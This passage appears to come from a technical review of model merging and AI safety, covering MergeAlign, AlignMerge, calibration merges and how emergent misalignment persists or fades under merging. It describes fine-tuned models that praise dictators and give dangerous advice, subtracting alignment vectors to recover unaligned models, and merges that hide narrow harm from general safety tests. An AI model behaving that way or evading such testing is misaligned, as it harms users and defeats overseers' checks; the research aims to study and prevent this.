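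Since θ + τ_d is the specialist itself, the merge adds the alignment vector to the specialist. Huang and colleagues did the same when they added Meta's chat vector to a model trained on Chinese text. RESTA, the repair method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, instead starts from a specialist that had safety training and lost part of it.

Thakkar and colleagues used two public specialist models, one for medicine and one for finance, that other developers had built from Llama-3-8B. They took the alignment vector from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured knowledge with five tests in each field. They tested safety with 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and 659 "red team" prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful answers. Automatic classifiers judged whether each answer was safe.

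| Llama-3-8B | Medical tests | BeaverTails, safe | Red team, safe | Financial tests | BeaverTails, safe | Red team, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 51.6 | 70.9% | 22.6% | 68.9 | 70.9% | 22.6% |
| Specialist | 61.4 | 67.8% | 29.7% | 74.5 | 79.7% | 53.0% |
| Aligned chat model | 58.1 | 99.3% | 98.8% | 70.8 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Specialist with ORPO | 59.8 | 81.5% | 45.8% | 74.1 | 83.7% | 49.6% |
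| Specialist with DPO | 59.5 | 68.5% | 39.6% | 70.4 | 68.5% | 35.1% |
| Slerp | 62.2 | 95.5% | 92.3% | 73.2 | 96.3% | 92.4% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 74.1 | 99.7% | 97.9% |

The merged models were about as safe as the chat model and scored within half a point of the specialists on average. Scores on individual tests changed more. In finance, the score for judging the sentiment of news sentences rose from 65.6 to 74.3, but the score for answering questions about company reports in a conversation fell from 74.4 to 67.6, which removed much of the benefit of using the specialist for that task.

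When asked how to make a walkway slippery, the unmerged specialist model listed methods. The merged model replied that this is generally not recommended because people could fall. Thakkar and colleagues didn't test whether the merged models also refuse to answer harmless questions.

The safety prompts were also general, and Thakkar and colleagues leave tests of safety within medicine or finance to future work. Such tests matter because a medical model can do harm without complying with a harmful request, for example by confidently stating a wrong dose. Song and Zheng list factual accuracy and expressing uncertainty properly among the safety properties medical models need, and describe preserving them in a merge as an open problem.

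### Comparison with preference training

Thakkar and colleagues also tried giving the specialists new safety training instead, with the results in the ORPO and DPO rows. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) is similar to DPO but doesn't need a second copy of the model for reference. With each method, they trained a LoRA module on 7,000 examples from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between answers. ORPO made the medical model safer on both tests but had mixed effects on the finance model. DPO reduced the finance model's share of safe answers to the red-team prompts from 53.0% to 35.1%.

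Better training narrowed the gap with MergeAlign. When ORPO was applied to all the weights instead of a LoRA module, the medical model gave safe answers to 89.6% of BeaverTails prompts, but its medical score fell to 58.6. Returning to LoRA and training on the Safe-RLHF dataset instead gave 86.1% and 60.3. MergeAlign still scored higher on both measures, with 99.7% and 61.3.

The comparison shows that a company with a small budget does better to use a good existing alignment vector than to run a small amount of training, provided somebody has published an aligned relative of its specialist model. It doesn't show that addition is a better way to learn safety than training is, because MergeAlign reuses the result of Meta's alignment work, while the ORPO models had to learn from 7,000 examples. Thakkar and colleagues used only one aligned model for the Llama experiments. It had nearly perfect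 safety scores, and they point out that a weaker one might give a worse merge.

### Averaging at reduced strength

Slerp, short for spherical linear interpolation, blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line. It kept slightly less safety than MergeAlign did. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that this may be because Slerp interpolates all the weights, whereas MergeAlign combines only the changes from the pre-trained model. The more likely explanation is that averaging weakens the alignment vector, which MergeAlign adds at full strength. An ordinary average of all the weights gives the same result as adding both models' changes to the pre-trained model with coefficients that sum to 1. Almost the same is true of Slerp when the two models are close together, because its path is then nearly straight.

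Other results in the paper support this. Thakkar and colleagues tried Slerp on the medical model with different weights. When the aligned model had 30% of the weight, 79.4% of answers to the red-team prompts were safe. This rose to 88.5% with 70% of the weight, while MergeAlign at full strength reached 98.3%. The medical score stayed between 61.3 and 62.1 throughout. They also tried lower coefficients for MergeAlign and found that 1 worked best for both vectors, though they tested no values above 1.

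They suggest that MergeAlign also succeeds because the merged model lies about equally far from its two parents in weight space. But the merged model differs from the specialist by exactly τ_a and from the aligned model by exactly τ_d. Equal distances therefore show only that the two vectors have similar lengths, and length doesn't measure safety or knowledge.

### Where MergeAlign failed

Thakkar and colleagues also merged the aligned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two Qwen specialists. The programming specialist became safer and kept nearly all of its skill, but the maths specialist became less safe and got worse at maths.

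They suspect that reasoning ability is very sensitive to changes in the weights. That could explain the loss of maths ability but doesn't easily explain the loss of safety, since the merge added an alignment vector at full strength. A merge that disrupts the network badly enough could weaken both. Thinning the vectors with DARE at a drop rate of 50% improved maths and safety somewhat, which is consistent with interference, but the merge still failed.

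### When one of the merged models is unsafe

Hammoud is more pessimistic about merging in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), warning that merging methods often don't account for safety and can produce highly misaligned models.

Later accounts of this result are inconsistent. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that safe models can become unsafe when merged, but in the same passage describes the central finding as a single misaligned model determining the safety of the whole merge. The original paper's subtitle supports only the second description. A developer choosing models to merge can test each one and leave out any that is unsafe, but this isn't enough if safe models can become unsafe when combined.

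Hammoud's remedy applies to data-aware merging, a group of methods that use example data to choose how much each model contributes. If the examples cover only the specialist skills, nothing in the choice rewards refusals. Hammoud adds generated safety examples, so that the procedure treats alignment as one more skill to maximise. In general form, the merge chooses its coefficients λ to minimise

L_skill(θ(λ)) + L_safety(θ(λ))

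where θ(λ) is the merged model and each L is its loss on one kind of example.

Suppose a merge has one coefficient, a, the weight of the aligned model, and that the loss is (a − 0.2)² on maths examples and (a − 1)² on safety examples. With maths examples alone, the best choice is a = 0.2. With both sets, it is a = 0.6, midway between the two optima. Adding safety data moves the choice towards the aligned model, but the merged model still can't be better than the best one that some value of a produces. A developer would need more coefficients, such as one for each layer, to have a chance of keeping both skills.

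The method also depends on what the examples cover. If they contain only direct requests for harmful content, the chosen merge may still fail on jailbreaks, and if they contain only refusals, it may refuse too often. Roy and colleagues raise the same concern about generated safety data.

### Penalising changes that affect alignment

Roy and colleagues propose AlignMerge, which tries to keep the merged model close to an aligned one in the directions that matter most for safety. It starts from the aligned model, θ_IT, and looks for a change δ to its weights. Each specialist k has its own difference from the aligned model, Δ_k = θ_k − θ_IT. The method chooses δ to minimise

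Σ w_k ‖δ − Δ_k‖²_G + λ_align ‖P_A δ‖²_{F_A} + λ_bud [max(0, A_min − A(θ_IT + δ))]²

The first term pulls the merged model towards the specialists, each weighted by w_k. It measures distance using G, the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. The more a change affects the outputs, the longer the distance it counts as. In an example from the paper, G has the values 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so changing the two weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂ gives a penalty of 9Δ₁² + Δ₂². A change of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the penalty if it is made to the first weight and 0.01 if it is made to the second.

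The second term penalizes changes that affect alignment. P_A projects δ onto a set of alignment-related directions, and F_A is a Fisher matrix weighted towards alignment. The third term sets a soft lower limit on the model's alignment score, A. It is zero while the merged model scores above A_min, the lowest acceptable score, and grows as the score falls below A_min. A_min could be a chosen fraction of the aligned model's score, for example.

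A case with independent weights shows how the first two terms interact. For a weight with ordinary sensitivity g and alignment sensitivity f, the best change is

δ = gΔ / (g + λ_align f)

where Δ is the average change that the specialists call for. Suppose Δ is 0.10 for each of two weights, with g = 1 and λ_align = 1. If f is 9 for the first weight, the merge changes it by only 0.01. If f is 0 for the second, the merge makes the full change of 0.10. IRR, one of the repair methods, makes a similar distinction between weights, but it resets the selected ones completely, whereas AlignMerge shrinks their changes by degrees.

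The choice of starting point makes this protection more necessary. If a specialist came directly from the pre-trained model, it never received the alignment vector, and its difference from the aligned model is

Δ = (θ + τ_d) − (θ + τ_a) = τ_d − τ_a

Moving the aligned model towards such a specialist therefore subtracts part of the alignment vector. AlignMerge has to block that subtraction while keeping the rest of the change. MergeAlign avoids the problem by measuring both vectors from the pre-trained model.

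Roy and colleagues tested AlignMerge on five model families: Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2. They report that the merged models were better aligned than those made with TIES, SafeMERGE and other merging methods, and at least as skilled as the best specialist. They measured alignment with toxicity scores, ratings from a language model, and the Alignment Quality Index, which is based on how cleanly a model's activations separate safe from unsafe prompts.

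The index is weaker evidence than the other two measures because AlignMerge optimises it directly, as the score A in the third term, so an improvement is expected. A model could also separate the two kinds of prompt well internally and still answer both. Direct optimisation also limits what can be learned from the tests in which Roy and colleagues remove parts of the method. The merged model moved much further in the alignment-related directions without the second term, and it fell below the minimum index score more often without the third. The two terms penalise these outcomes, so the tests mainly confirm that the optimisation works as intended.

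Roy and colleagues criticise earlier methods for offering no guarantee of safety, but AlignMerge gives no firm guarantee about the model's answers either. Its limit is also soft, so a large enough gain elsewhere in the objective can outweigh a breach.

Roy and colleagues report that AlignMerge outperforms "MergeAlign", but two methods have that name. They mean Hammoud's method, whose code repository is called MergeAlign, so the comparison isn't evidence that AlignMerge improves on the simple addition tested by Thakkar and colleagues.

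### Mixing pre-trained weights back in

Sometimes the less safe model in a merge is the pre-trained version of the aligned model. Alignment training can make a model overconfident, and a developer may try to undo this by moving its weights part of the way back toward their pre-trained values. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested this on Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*.

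A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. To measure this, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right. It gives another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 50% of those right. Its error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

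Alignment training raised the Gemma models' average confidence on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from around 40% to over 90%, but their accuracy didn't rise correspondingly. The 12-billion-weight model scored 34.7% before alignment and 33.6% after.

Hu and colleagues interpolated between each pre-trained model (λ = 0) and its aligned version (λ = 1), mainly with Slerp. In the table, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU, with ten options per question. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so a lower score is safer. A higher ToxiGen score is safer here, unlike in Damirchi and colleagues' experiment.

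| | λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| | 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| | 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| | 1 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 43.6% | 0.06 | 29.4% | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| | 0.5 | 45.5% | 0.15 | 51.4% | 58.5 | 62.1 |
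| | 0.9 | 45.0% | 0.28 | 56.8% | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| | 1 | 43.1% | 0.45 | 71.4% | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The halfway merges cut the aligned models' calibration error by half or more and were more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either the aligned or the pre-trained models. For the two largest Gemma models, the best merge beat the aligned model by more than four percentage points but the pre-trained model by only about two.

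Mixing in just 10% of the pre-trained weights lowered the score on ToxiGen, a safety test, by 28 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. At the halfway point, which Hu and colleagues recommend as a simple default, the Gemma model scored almost exactly the same on ToxiGen as the pre-trained model. It had also lost nearly 30 points on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions.

Instruction following was fragile in other models as well. For Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues highlight the merge at λ = 0.9, which slightly improved the model's score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and reduced its calibration error there from 0.198 to 0.074. The same merge lowered its IFEval score from 73.0% to 39.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B, a straight-line merge at λ = 0.6 scored 32.7% on IFEval and the Slerp merge scored 53.4%, though both were equally accurate on MMLU-Pro. Problems with answer format could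 explain this gap, since a multiple-choice test like MMLU-Pro wouldn't reveal them.

Extending the vector beyond the aligned model didn't help. At λ = 2, the Gemma model's IFEval score was 10.3%, and its accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 55.8% to 0.6%. But personality vectors left instruction following stable at the same coefficient. Personality training on 10,000 dialogues probably changes the weights much less than a developer's whole alignment process does, so doubling that change would do less damage.

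A developer who only wants better calibration can use temperature scaling instead of merging. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which lowers the model's confidence without changing which answer ranks first. Hu and colleagues object that this can't raise accuracy and needs labelled examples for each task. But it doesn't change the weights, so it avoids the loss of alignment seen in the merges.

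### Whether every merge is as safe as the pre-trained model

Hu and colleagues' own scores don't support their claim that any merge between a pre-trained model and its aligned version is "inherently at least as safe" as the pre-trained model. All nine Qwen merges did worse than the pre-trained model on ToxiGen (57.8 to 59.3, against 60.3). All nine Gemma merges scored higher on WMDP than both parent models, which means they had more hazardous knowledge available. These differences are at most 2.6 points, and Hu and colleagues give no error bars, so the scores don't prove that the merges are less safe, but they do show that the claim isn't established.

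A merged model can score outside the range between its parents, as happened on MMLU-Pro, so the claim doesn't follow from the way merging works either. Hu and colleagues present the extra accuracy as a benefit. But WMDP also tests knowledge, so whatever improves a merge on MMLU-Pro could also improve it on WMDP, where a higher score is a risk.

They also argue that merging creates no new risk because anyone can already download the pre-trained model. This covers what a determined attacker could obtain, but not how the merged model behaves with ordinary users. The halfway Gemma merge follows instructions more than twice as often as the pre-trained model but scores no better on ToxiGen. A model that follows instructions more often can be more dangerous than one that mostly continues text, even if they are equally toxic. Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP measures how often a model complies with harmful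 requests, so the experiment doesn't test this possibility.

Moving an aligned model's weights back towards those of the pre-trained model subtracts part of the alignment vector. Song and Zheng warn that people could misuse this subtraction to recover an unaligned model. A developer who wants better calibration makes the same edit but subtracts less of the vector.

### Merging publicly shared models

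Most merging experiments use specialists with clearly different roles, such as medicine and maths. Models on public sharing sites often overlap or conflict, because many developers train on similar data for different purposes. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested whether merging such models still helps.

One study took four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. It merged these versions in groups of 2 to 12, with up to 15 random groups of each size, and scored the results on 16 standard tests. Of the six merging methods tested, only plain task arithmetic reliably improved on the original model and on every individual fine-tuned version. The average gain was generally less than 1%.

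TIES stayed close to the original model's performance, partly because the merge was weak. Hitit and colleagues added the task vectors for plain arithmetic with a coefficient of 1, but for TIES they averaged the trimmed vectors and multiplied the result by 0.1, which is too small a change to move a model far in any direction. They chose these settings in a separate search, so stronger TIES merges may have done worse. Model Stock also stayed close to the original. It sets the merge strength from the angles between the models and weakens the merge when they differ more, as public models tend to.

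MergeAlign's near-complete retention of skill shouldn't be expected from merging an arbitrary collection of models. MergeAlign combined a vector that supplied knowledge with one that supplied alignment, and each came from a large, deliberate training effort.

The 16 tests cover reasoning, common sense and factual knowledge, including medical exam questions, but none measures refusals or toxicity. A merged model could therefore gain 1% on average and lose its safety training without anyone noticing. A developer who merges a dozen public models has to add safety tests for both the original models and the merged one.

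### Why the safety results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how much weight the merge gives the alignment vector and how the other model affects safety. Suppose the alignment vector contributes 1 unit of safety, a specialist trained only on medical text contributes 0, and one trained to answer harmful requests contributes −1. If these amounts simply add, merging the alignment vector with the medical specialist gives 0.5 in an equal average and 1 in a full-strength sum, while merging it with the specialist trained on harmful requests gives 0 either way.

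| | Specialist carrying 0 | Specialist carrying −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum at full strength | 1 | 0 |
| Equal average | 0.5 | 0 |

MergeAlign fits the top left cell. On three of its four safety comparisons, the specialist was safer than the pre-trained model it came from, so the domain vectors seem to have pushed the model only slightly towards harmful answers. Hammoud's warning about one bad model applies to the right column, where the specialist cancels the alignment vector under either method. The positive and negative results are compatible if Hammoud's unsafe model had learned to comply with harmful requests, while MergeAlign's specialists had merely not learned to refuse them.

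The ancestry of the specialist matters as well. If a developer made it by fine-tuning the aligned model, then both parents contain the alignment vector. Writing u for the effect of that fine-tuning, their average is

½(θ + τ_a) + ½(θ + τ_a + u) = θ + τ_a + ½u

Averaging an aligned model with a specialist fine-tuned from it keeps the alignment vector at full strength but halves both the new skill and any damage to safety, so the result should be safer than the specialist. Averaging the aligned model with a pre-trained model, or with a model fine-tuned directly from one, weakens the alignment vector.

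Simple addition can't explain all the results. Thakkar and colleagues' Slerp merge gave the two parents equal weight on average, yet the merged medical model still gave safe answers to 92% of the red-team prompts. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, merges with 90% of the alignment vector had ToxiGen scores much closer to the pre-trained model's than to the aligned model's. This discrepancy could come from the models or from the tests, since both differed. Thakkar and colleagues counted safe answers to harmful prompts, and refusal of such prompts may survive dilution better than whatever ToxiGen measures. Neither group ran the other's tests, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

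The choice of layers may matter too. In their main Slerp merge, Thakkar and colleagues took the first and last layers entirely from the aligned model and the middle layer from the specialist, with a gradual change in between. This layered version gave safe answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the version with 70% of the aligned model in every layer, even though the layered version contained less of the aligned model overall. This suggests that the outer layers contribute more to refusal than the middle ones, at least in this model. However, this is a single comparison, and they had picked the layered version because it performed best.

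## Whether broad misalignment survives merging as trained skills do

Fine-tuning an aligned model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad yet uneven across questions, so measured rates depend on what researchers ask. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected,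 but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

The task vector of such a model contains both the behaviour taught by the training data and a broader one that was not a training target. Scaling the vector down may weaken them at different rates. Sun and colleagues found that personality scores changed smoothly with the scaling coefficient, but in their work personality was the training target.

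### How the two behaviours were scored

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested this on four publicly released LoRA adapters, the small files that hold the weight changes from LoRA training. They used two adapters each for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice.

Zhou and Rodolà measured the broad behaviour with eight general questions, about topics such as ruling the world or a difficult spouse. To measure the trained behaviour, they adapted the same eight questions to the adapter's field. For example, a doctor or a financial adviser asked how to make money quickly. A language model scored each answer for alignment and coherence. Answers counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The medical questions came with the released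 adapters. Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial questions themselves, and they recommend treating the medical results as the main evidence.

Retention is the share of answers that are misaligned after merging, divided by the share before merging. Neither base model gave any misaligned answers on either set, so retention runs from 0% to about 100%. A second judge model and one human annotator agreed well with the first judge on which answers were misaligned.

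### Merging with an unrelated adapter

To dilute a misaligned adapter, Zhou and Rodolà mixed it with a partner that lacked the misalignment:

τ_merged = (1 − m) τ_misaligned + m τ_partner

Here m is the partner's share, so the misaligned task vector has a scaling coefficient of 1 − m. They first rescaled the partner so that its changes in each part of the network were as large as the misaligned adapter's.

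Both behaviours weakened, and the broad one usually weakened faster. When the partner had a 40% share of the merge, the Qwen medical adapter kept 37% of its trained behaviour and 10% of its broad misalignment. Across the four adapters and seven values of m, retention was significantly higher for the trained behaviour in 22 of 28 comparisons and for the broad behaviour in none. Most of the other six were at the ends of the range, where dilution had barely weakened the behaviours or had almost eliminated them.

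Broad misalignment generally fell more than the trained behaviour, whichever adapter was merged in. On Llama, Zhou and Rodolà repeated the test with maths and document-retrieval adapters and found a significant gap in 22 of 28 further comparisons. An adapter with random weights, merged at a 25% share, had a similar effect on the Qwen medical adapter, reducing its broad misalignment to 38% and its trained behaviour to 67%. But for the Qwen financial adapter, the two figures were almost equal, at 87% and 88%.

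Developers don't normally rescale adapters before merging them. Without rescaling, the maths adapter still removed the broad behaviour faster than the narrow one, but the retrieval adapter removed both when it made up only 10% of the merge, so a strongly aligned adapter can eliminate the narrow harm too.

When the partner is weaker, broad misalignment disappears before the narrow harmful behavior does, which creates a problem for safety testing. A developer might merge a suspicious adapter with harmless ones, ask the model general questions and find nothing wrong, even though it still gives dangerous advice in the field the adapter was trained on.

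### Merging two misaligned adapters

Zhou and Rodolà got a very different result when they merged a medical adapter with a financial one, since both carry the broad misalignment. The table shows how much of it remained. For these pairs, the baseline is a weighted average of the two parent adapters' misalignment rates.

| Broad misalignment retained | m = 0.1 | m = 0.2 | m = 0.3 | m = 0.4 | m = 0.5 |
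|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |

Simple algebra accounts for most of this. Suppose both task vectors contain the same broad change b, plus a narrow change of their own, s₁ or s₂. Then

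(1 − m)(b + s₁) + m(b + s₂) = b + (1 − m)s₁ + ms₂

The broad change keeps its full strength for any m, while both narrow changes weaken. Such a merge should therefore lose the trained behaviours before the broad misalignment, the reverse of what happens with a harmless partner. Zhou and Rodolà don't report the trained behaviours for these merges, so their results don't test this prediction.

Other evidence suggests that separately trained models do share something like b. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five attention heads most closely linked to misalignment were the same in every fine-tuned model. (Attention heads move information between tokens.) Nadaf measured a similarity of 0.90 among the activation changes in three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

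### Comparing merging methods

Zhou and Rodolà also kept the adapters fixed and varied the merging method. Each cell below gives the retention of broad misalignment first and of the trained behaviour second.

| | Qwen, m = 0.1 | Qwen, m = 0.25 | Llama, m = 0.1 | Llama, m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 85% / 85% | 36% / 57% | 63% / 82% | 25% / 53% |
| DARE | 86% / 85% | 50% / 66% | 71% / 87% | 38% / 60% |
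| Magnitude pruning | 76% / 82% | 37% / 57% | 70% / 87% | 20% / 41% |
| TIES | 48% / 66% | 19% / 44% | 39% / 65% | 20% / 29% |
| DARE with TIES | 55% / 73% | 25% / 48% | 37% / 73% | 15% / 36% |

They conclude that merging methods designed to reduce interference remove the most of both behaviours and are somewhat more selective against the broad one. This is true of TIES, alone or combined with DARE, but DARE alone was among the methods that removed the least. They also count methods based on singular vectors as interference-reducing but report no results for them.

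The apparent selectivity may only mean that TIES dilutes the adapter more strongly at the same m. It is fairer to compare methods at points where they kept the same amount of trained behaviour. On Llama, DARE, magnitude pruning, TIES and the combined method each kept 36% of it at some value of m between 0.2 and 0.3, and at those points they kept similar amounts of the broad misalignment, from 14% to 17%. The methods differed more on Qwen, where TIES kept 26% of the broad misalignment and linear merging kept 34% with half the trained behaviour left. With only about 480 answers per setting, a gap of that size is weak evidence that TIES targets the broad trait.

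Trimming small weight changes, the first step of TIES, doesn't seem to cause most of the loss. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest 25% of an adapter's changes, without merging it, Qwen retained 74% of its broad misalignment and 86% of its trained behaviour. Llama retained 57% and 80%.

### Whether the scoring threshold creates the gap

Zhou and Rodolà argue that broad misalignment fades faster because an adapter stores its trained behaviour redundantly across many weight changes, so the trained behaviour can survive the loss of some of them, while the broad behaviour can't. But the scoring only counts answers below a threshold, so a gap could also appear if both behaviours weakened at the same rate.

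Suppose the unedited model's answers score 90 for alignment. At full strength, the adapter lowers them to 10 in its own field and to 25 on general questions, and each drop is proportional to the adapter's strength. At 80% strength, answers in the adapter's field score 26 and general answers score 38, so both drops have shrunk by a fifth. If answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned, however, all the answers in the field are still misaligned and none of the general answers are.

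To check for threshold effects, Zhou and Rodolà recalculated the 28 comparisons with alignment cutoffs from 20 to 50 and coherence cutoffs from 40 to 60. The trained behaviour had significantly higher retention in 19 to 22 of them each time, and the order never reversed, so the result doesn't depend on a cutoff of exactly 30. This matters because judges tend to give round scores. In one of Nadaf's experiments, more than four fifths of a misaligned Qwen model's answers scored either 20 or 30, so a one-step shift could change the measured rate substantially.

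Moving the cutoff doesn't rule out unequal starting strength, though. With a cutoff of 50, the general behaviour in the example would still disappear first, at about 62% strength compared with 50% for the trained one. The redundancy tests don't rule it out either, because they count misaligned answers in the same way. A better test would compare average alignment scores, or use only questions on which the two behaviours start equally strong.

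Some evidence suggests that the starting strength of misalignment affects how much of it survives. Nadaf tested published medical and financial adapters for the same Qwen model, apparently the ones Zhou and Rodolà used. In a short sample, the medical adapter gave broadly misaligned answers 7% of the time and the financial adapter 29%. Under random dilution, the financial adapter kept 87% of its broad misalignment, compared with 38% for the medical adapter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread less from one domain to others on tasks the original model had learned less well. Trained and broad misalignment can therefore start at quite different levels.

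This objection affects the explanation for the gap more than the practical warning about safety testing.

### Whether merging can replace joint training

Merging might also combine partial traits into a stronger one. Zhou and Rodolà tested this with activation oracles, which are adapters trained so that a model can answer questions about another model's activations. One oracle had learned to classify activations, another to answer questions about system prompts, and a third had learned both tasks together. The oracles had to extract a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had trained on.

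The jointly trained oracle found the word 23.7% of the time on Qwen3-8B, while neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the single-task oracles reached only 6.2% to 12.6%. After allowing for guessing, the best merge recovered 84% of the joint oracle's classification ability, but only 53% of its ability to find the word.

To see why, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the α and β that bring ατ₁ + βτ₂ closest to the joint oracle's task vector. The best combination accounted for only 37% of that vector's squared length. The remainder did nothing when they added it alone to the base model, but adding it to the best combination gradually restored the missing ability. No weighted sum of the two single-task vectors contains that remainder, so adjusting α and β can't supply it.

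### Adding four misaligned adapters

Nadaf made a similar comparison for emergent misalignment, alongside his main experiments, which block a "persona" subspace during training. He trained four adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one each on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. He then added all four task vectors at full strength, without further training, as a control for an adapter trained on all four subjects together. Each single-subject adapter was trained on a quarter of the 230,447 tokens used for the joint adapter, so both approaches used the same amount of data.

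He measured, in nats, how much more likely each model made a fixed set of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A gain of one nat makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely. On their own, the four adapters gained 108.6, 117.9, 122.8 and 122.9 nats. If their effects added up, the merged adapter would gain 472.2 nats.

| | Gain for misaligned answers (nats) | Gain for aligned answers (nats) | Answers judged misaligned |
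|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four separate gains | 472.2 | – | – |
| Four adapters merged | 115.6 | 62.1 | – |
| Trained on all four together | 128.2 | 83.9 | 26.9% |
| Trained on four harmless subjects | 115.2 | 77.2 | 1.0% |

The merged adapter gained about a quarter of the predicted 472.2 nats, less than three of the four single adapters did. This doesn't show that merging destroyed three quarters of the misalignment, because the predicted gain was not realistic. An answer's probability can't exceed 1, which limits the possible gain, and a single adapter already comes close to 128.2 nats, the highest value Nadaf observed for any adapter in the experiment. The insecure-code adapter gained 105.6 nats with an eighth of the full training budget and 111.8 with all of it.

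Fine-tuning in general also affects the measure. Training on harmless subjects raised the probability of the misaligned answers almost as much as the merge did, although a judge found only 1% of that model's own answers misaligned. Nadaf therefore relies on the difference between joint training and merging, where joint training scored 12.6 nats higher.

That result depends on the measure. If we subtract the gain for aligned answers from the gain for misaligned ones, the merged adapter leans further towards misalignment than the jointly trained one (53.5 compared with 44.4 nats). Nadaf reports no judged rate for the merged model, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two behaves worse.

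Results for pairs of adapters were also mixed. Merging did as well as joint training for code with medicine and for code with finance, but fell 6 nats short for finance with sports. The strongest conclusion is that these gains aren't additive at full strength, largely because the measure saturates.

The measure has no pass-or-fail threshold, so it avoids the problem with counting misaligned answers. But Nadaf didn't measure the merged adapter's trained behaviours, so his experiment can't show whether the broad trait fades faster than they do. Neither study rules out unequal starting strength as the reason for the gap.

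### Scaling down a harmful update

Zhou and Rodolà's results suggest that a developer who applied a task vector at reduced strength to remove broad misalignment would also lose much of the trained skill, even if the misalignment fades first. In the Qwen medical adapter, the dilution that removed 90% of the broad misalignment also removed 63% of the trained behaviour.

Those figures include the effect of the partner. Zhou and Rodolà also scaled adapters down without a partner, but they report only that the results went in the same direction. Their test of keeping a random subset of an adapter's changes is a closer substitute for the missing scaling figures. If they didn't rescale the changes they kept, which DARE does, then keeping 75% of them is on average the same as multiplying the task vector by 0.75, with some added noise.

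| Random share of changes kept | Qwen, broad / trained | Llama, broad / trained |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 48% / 67% | 36% / 59% |
| 50% | 1% / 7% | 1% / 6% |

Neither row offers a good compromise. These experiments also don't show how well a useful skill such as programming would survive, because the behaviour they trained was harmful advice.

Stopping training early may work better. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. They saved each model at intervals during training and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. In the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, these versions had learned 93% of the task on average and 75% in the worst case. This suggests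 that the models learned most of the task before the broad trait appeared, although the saved versions may have had some misalignment that the comparison didn't detect.

Later training steps may change a model's weights in different directions from earlier ones, so an early version isn't a scaled-down copy of the final model. That could explain why early stopping separates the two behaviours better than dilution does, though the models and training data also differed. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar benefit from smaller training steps. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

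Directly penalising a model for drifting from the original has a bigger drawback. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), this penalty suppresses emergent misalignment but also makes it much harder for a model to learn harmless tasks that differ from its existing behaviour.

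## Mathematical explanations of why adding weights works

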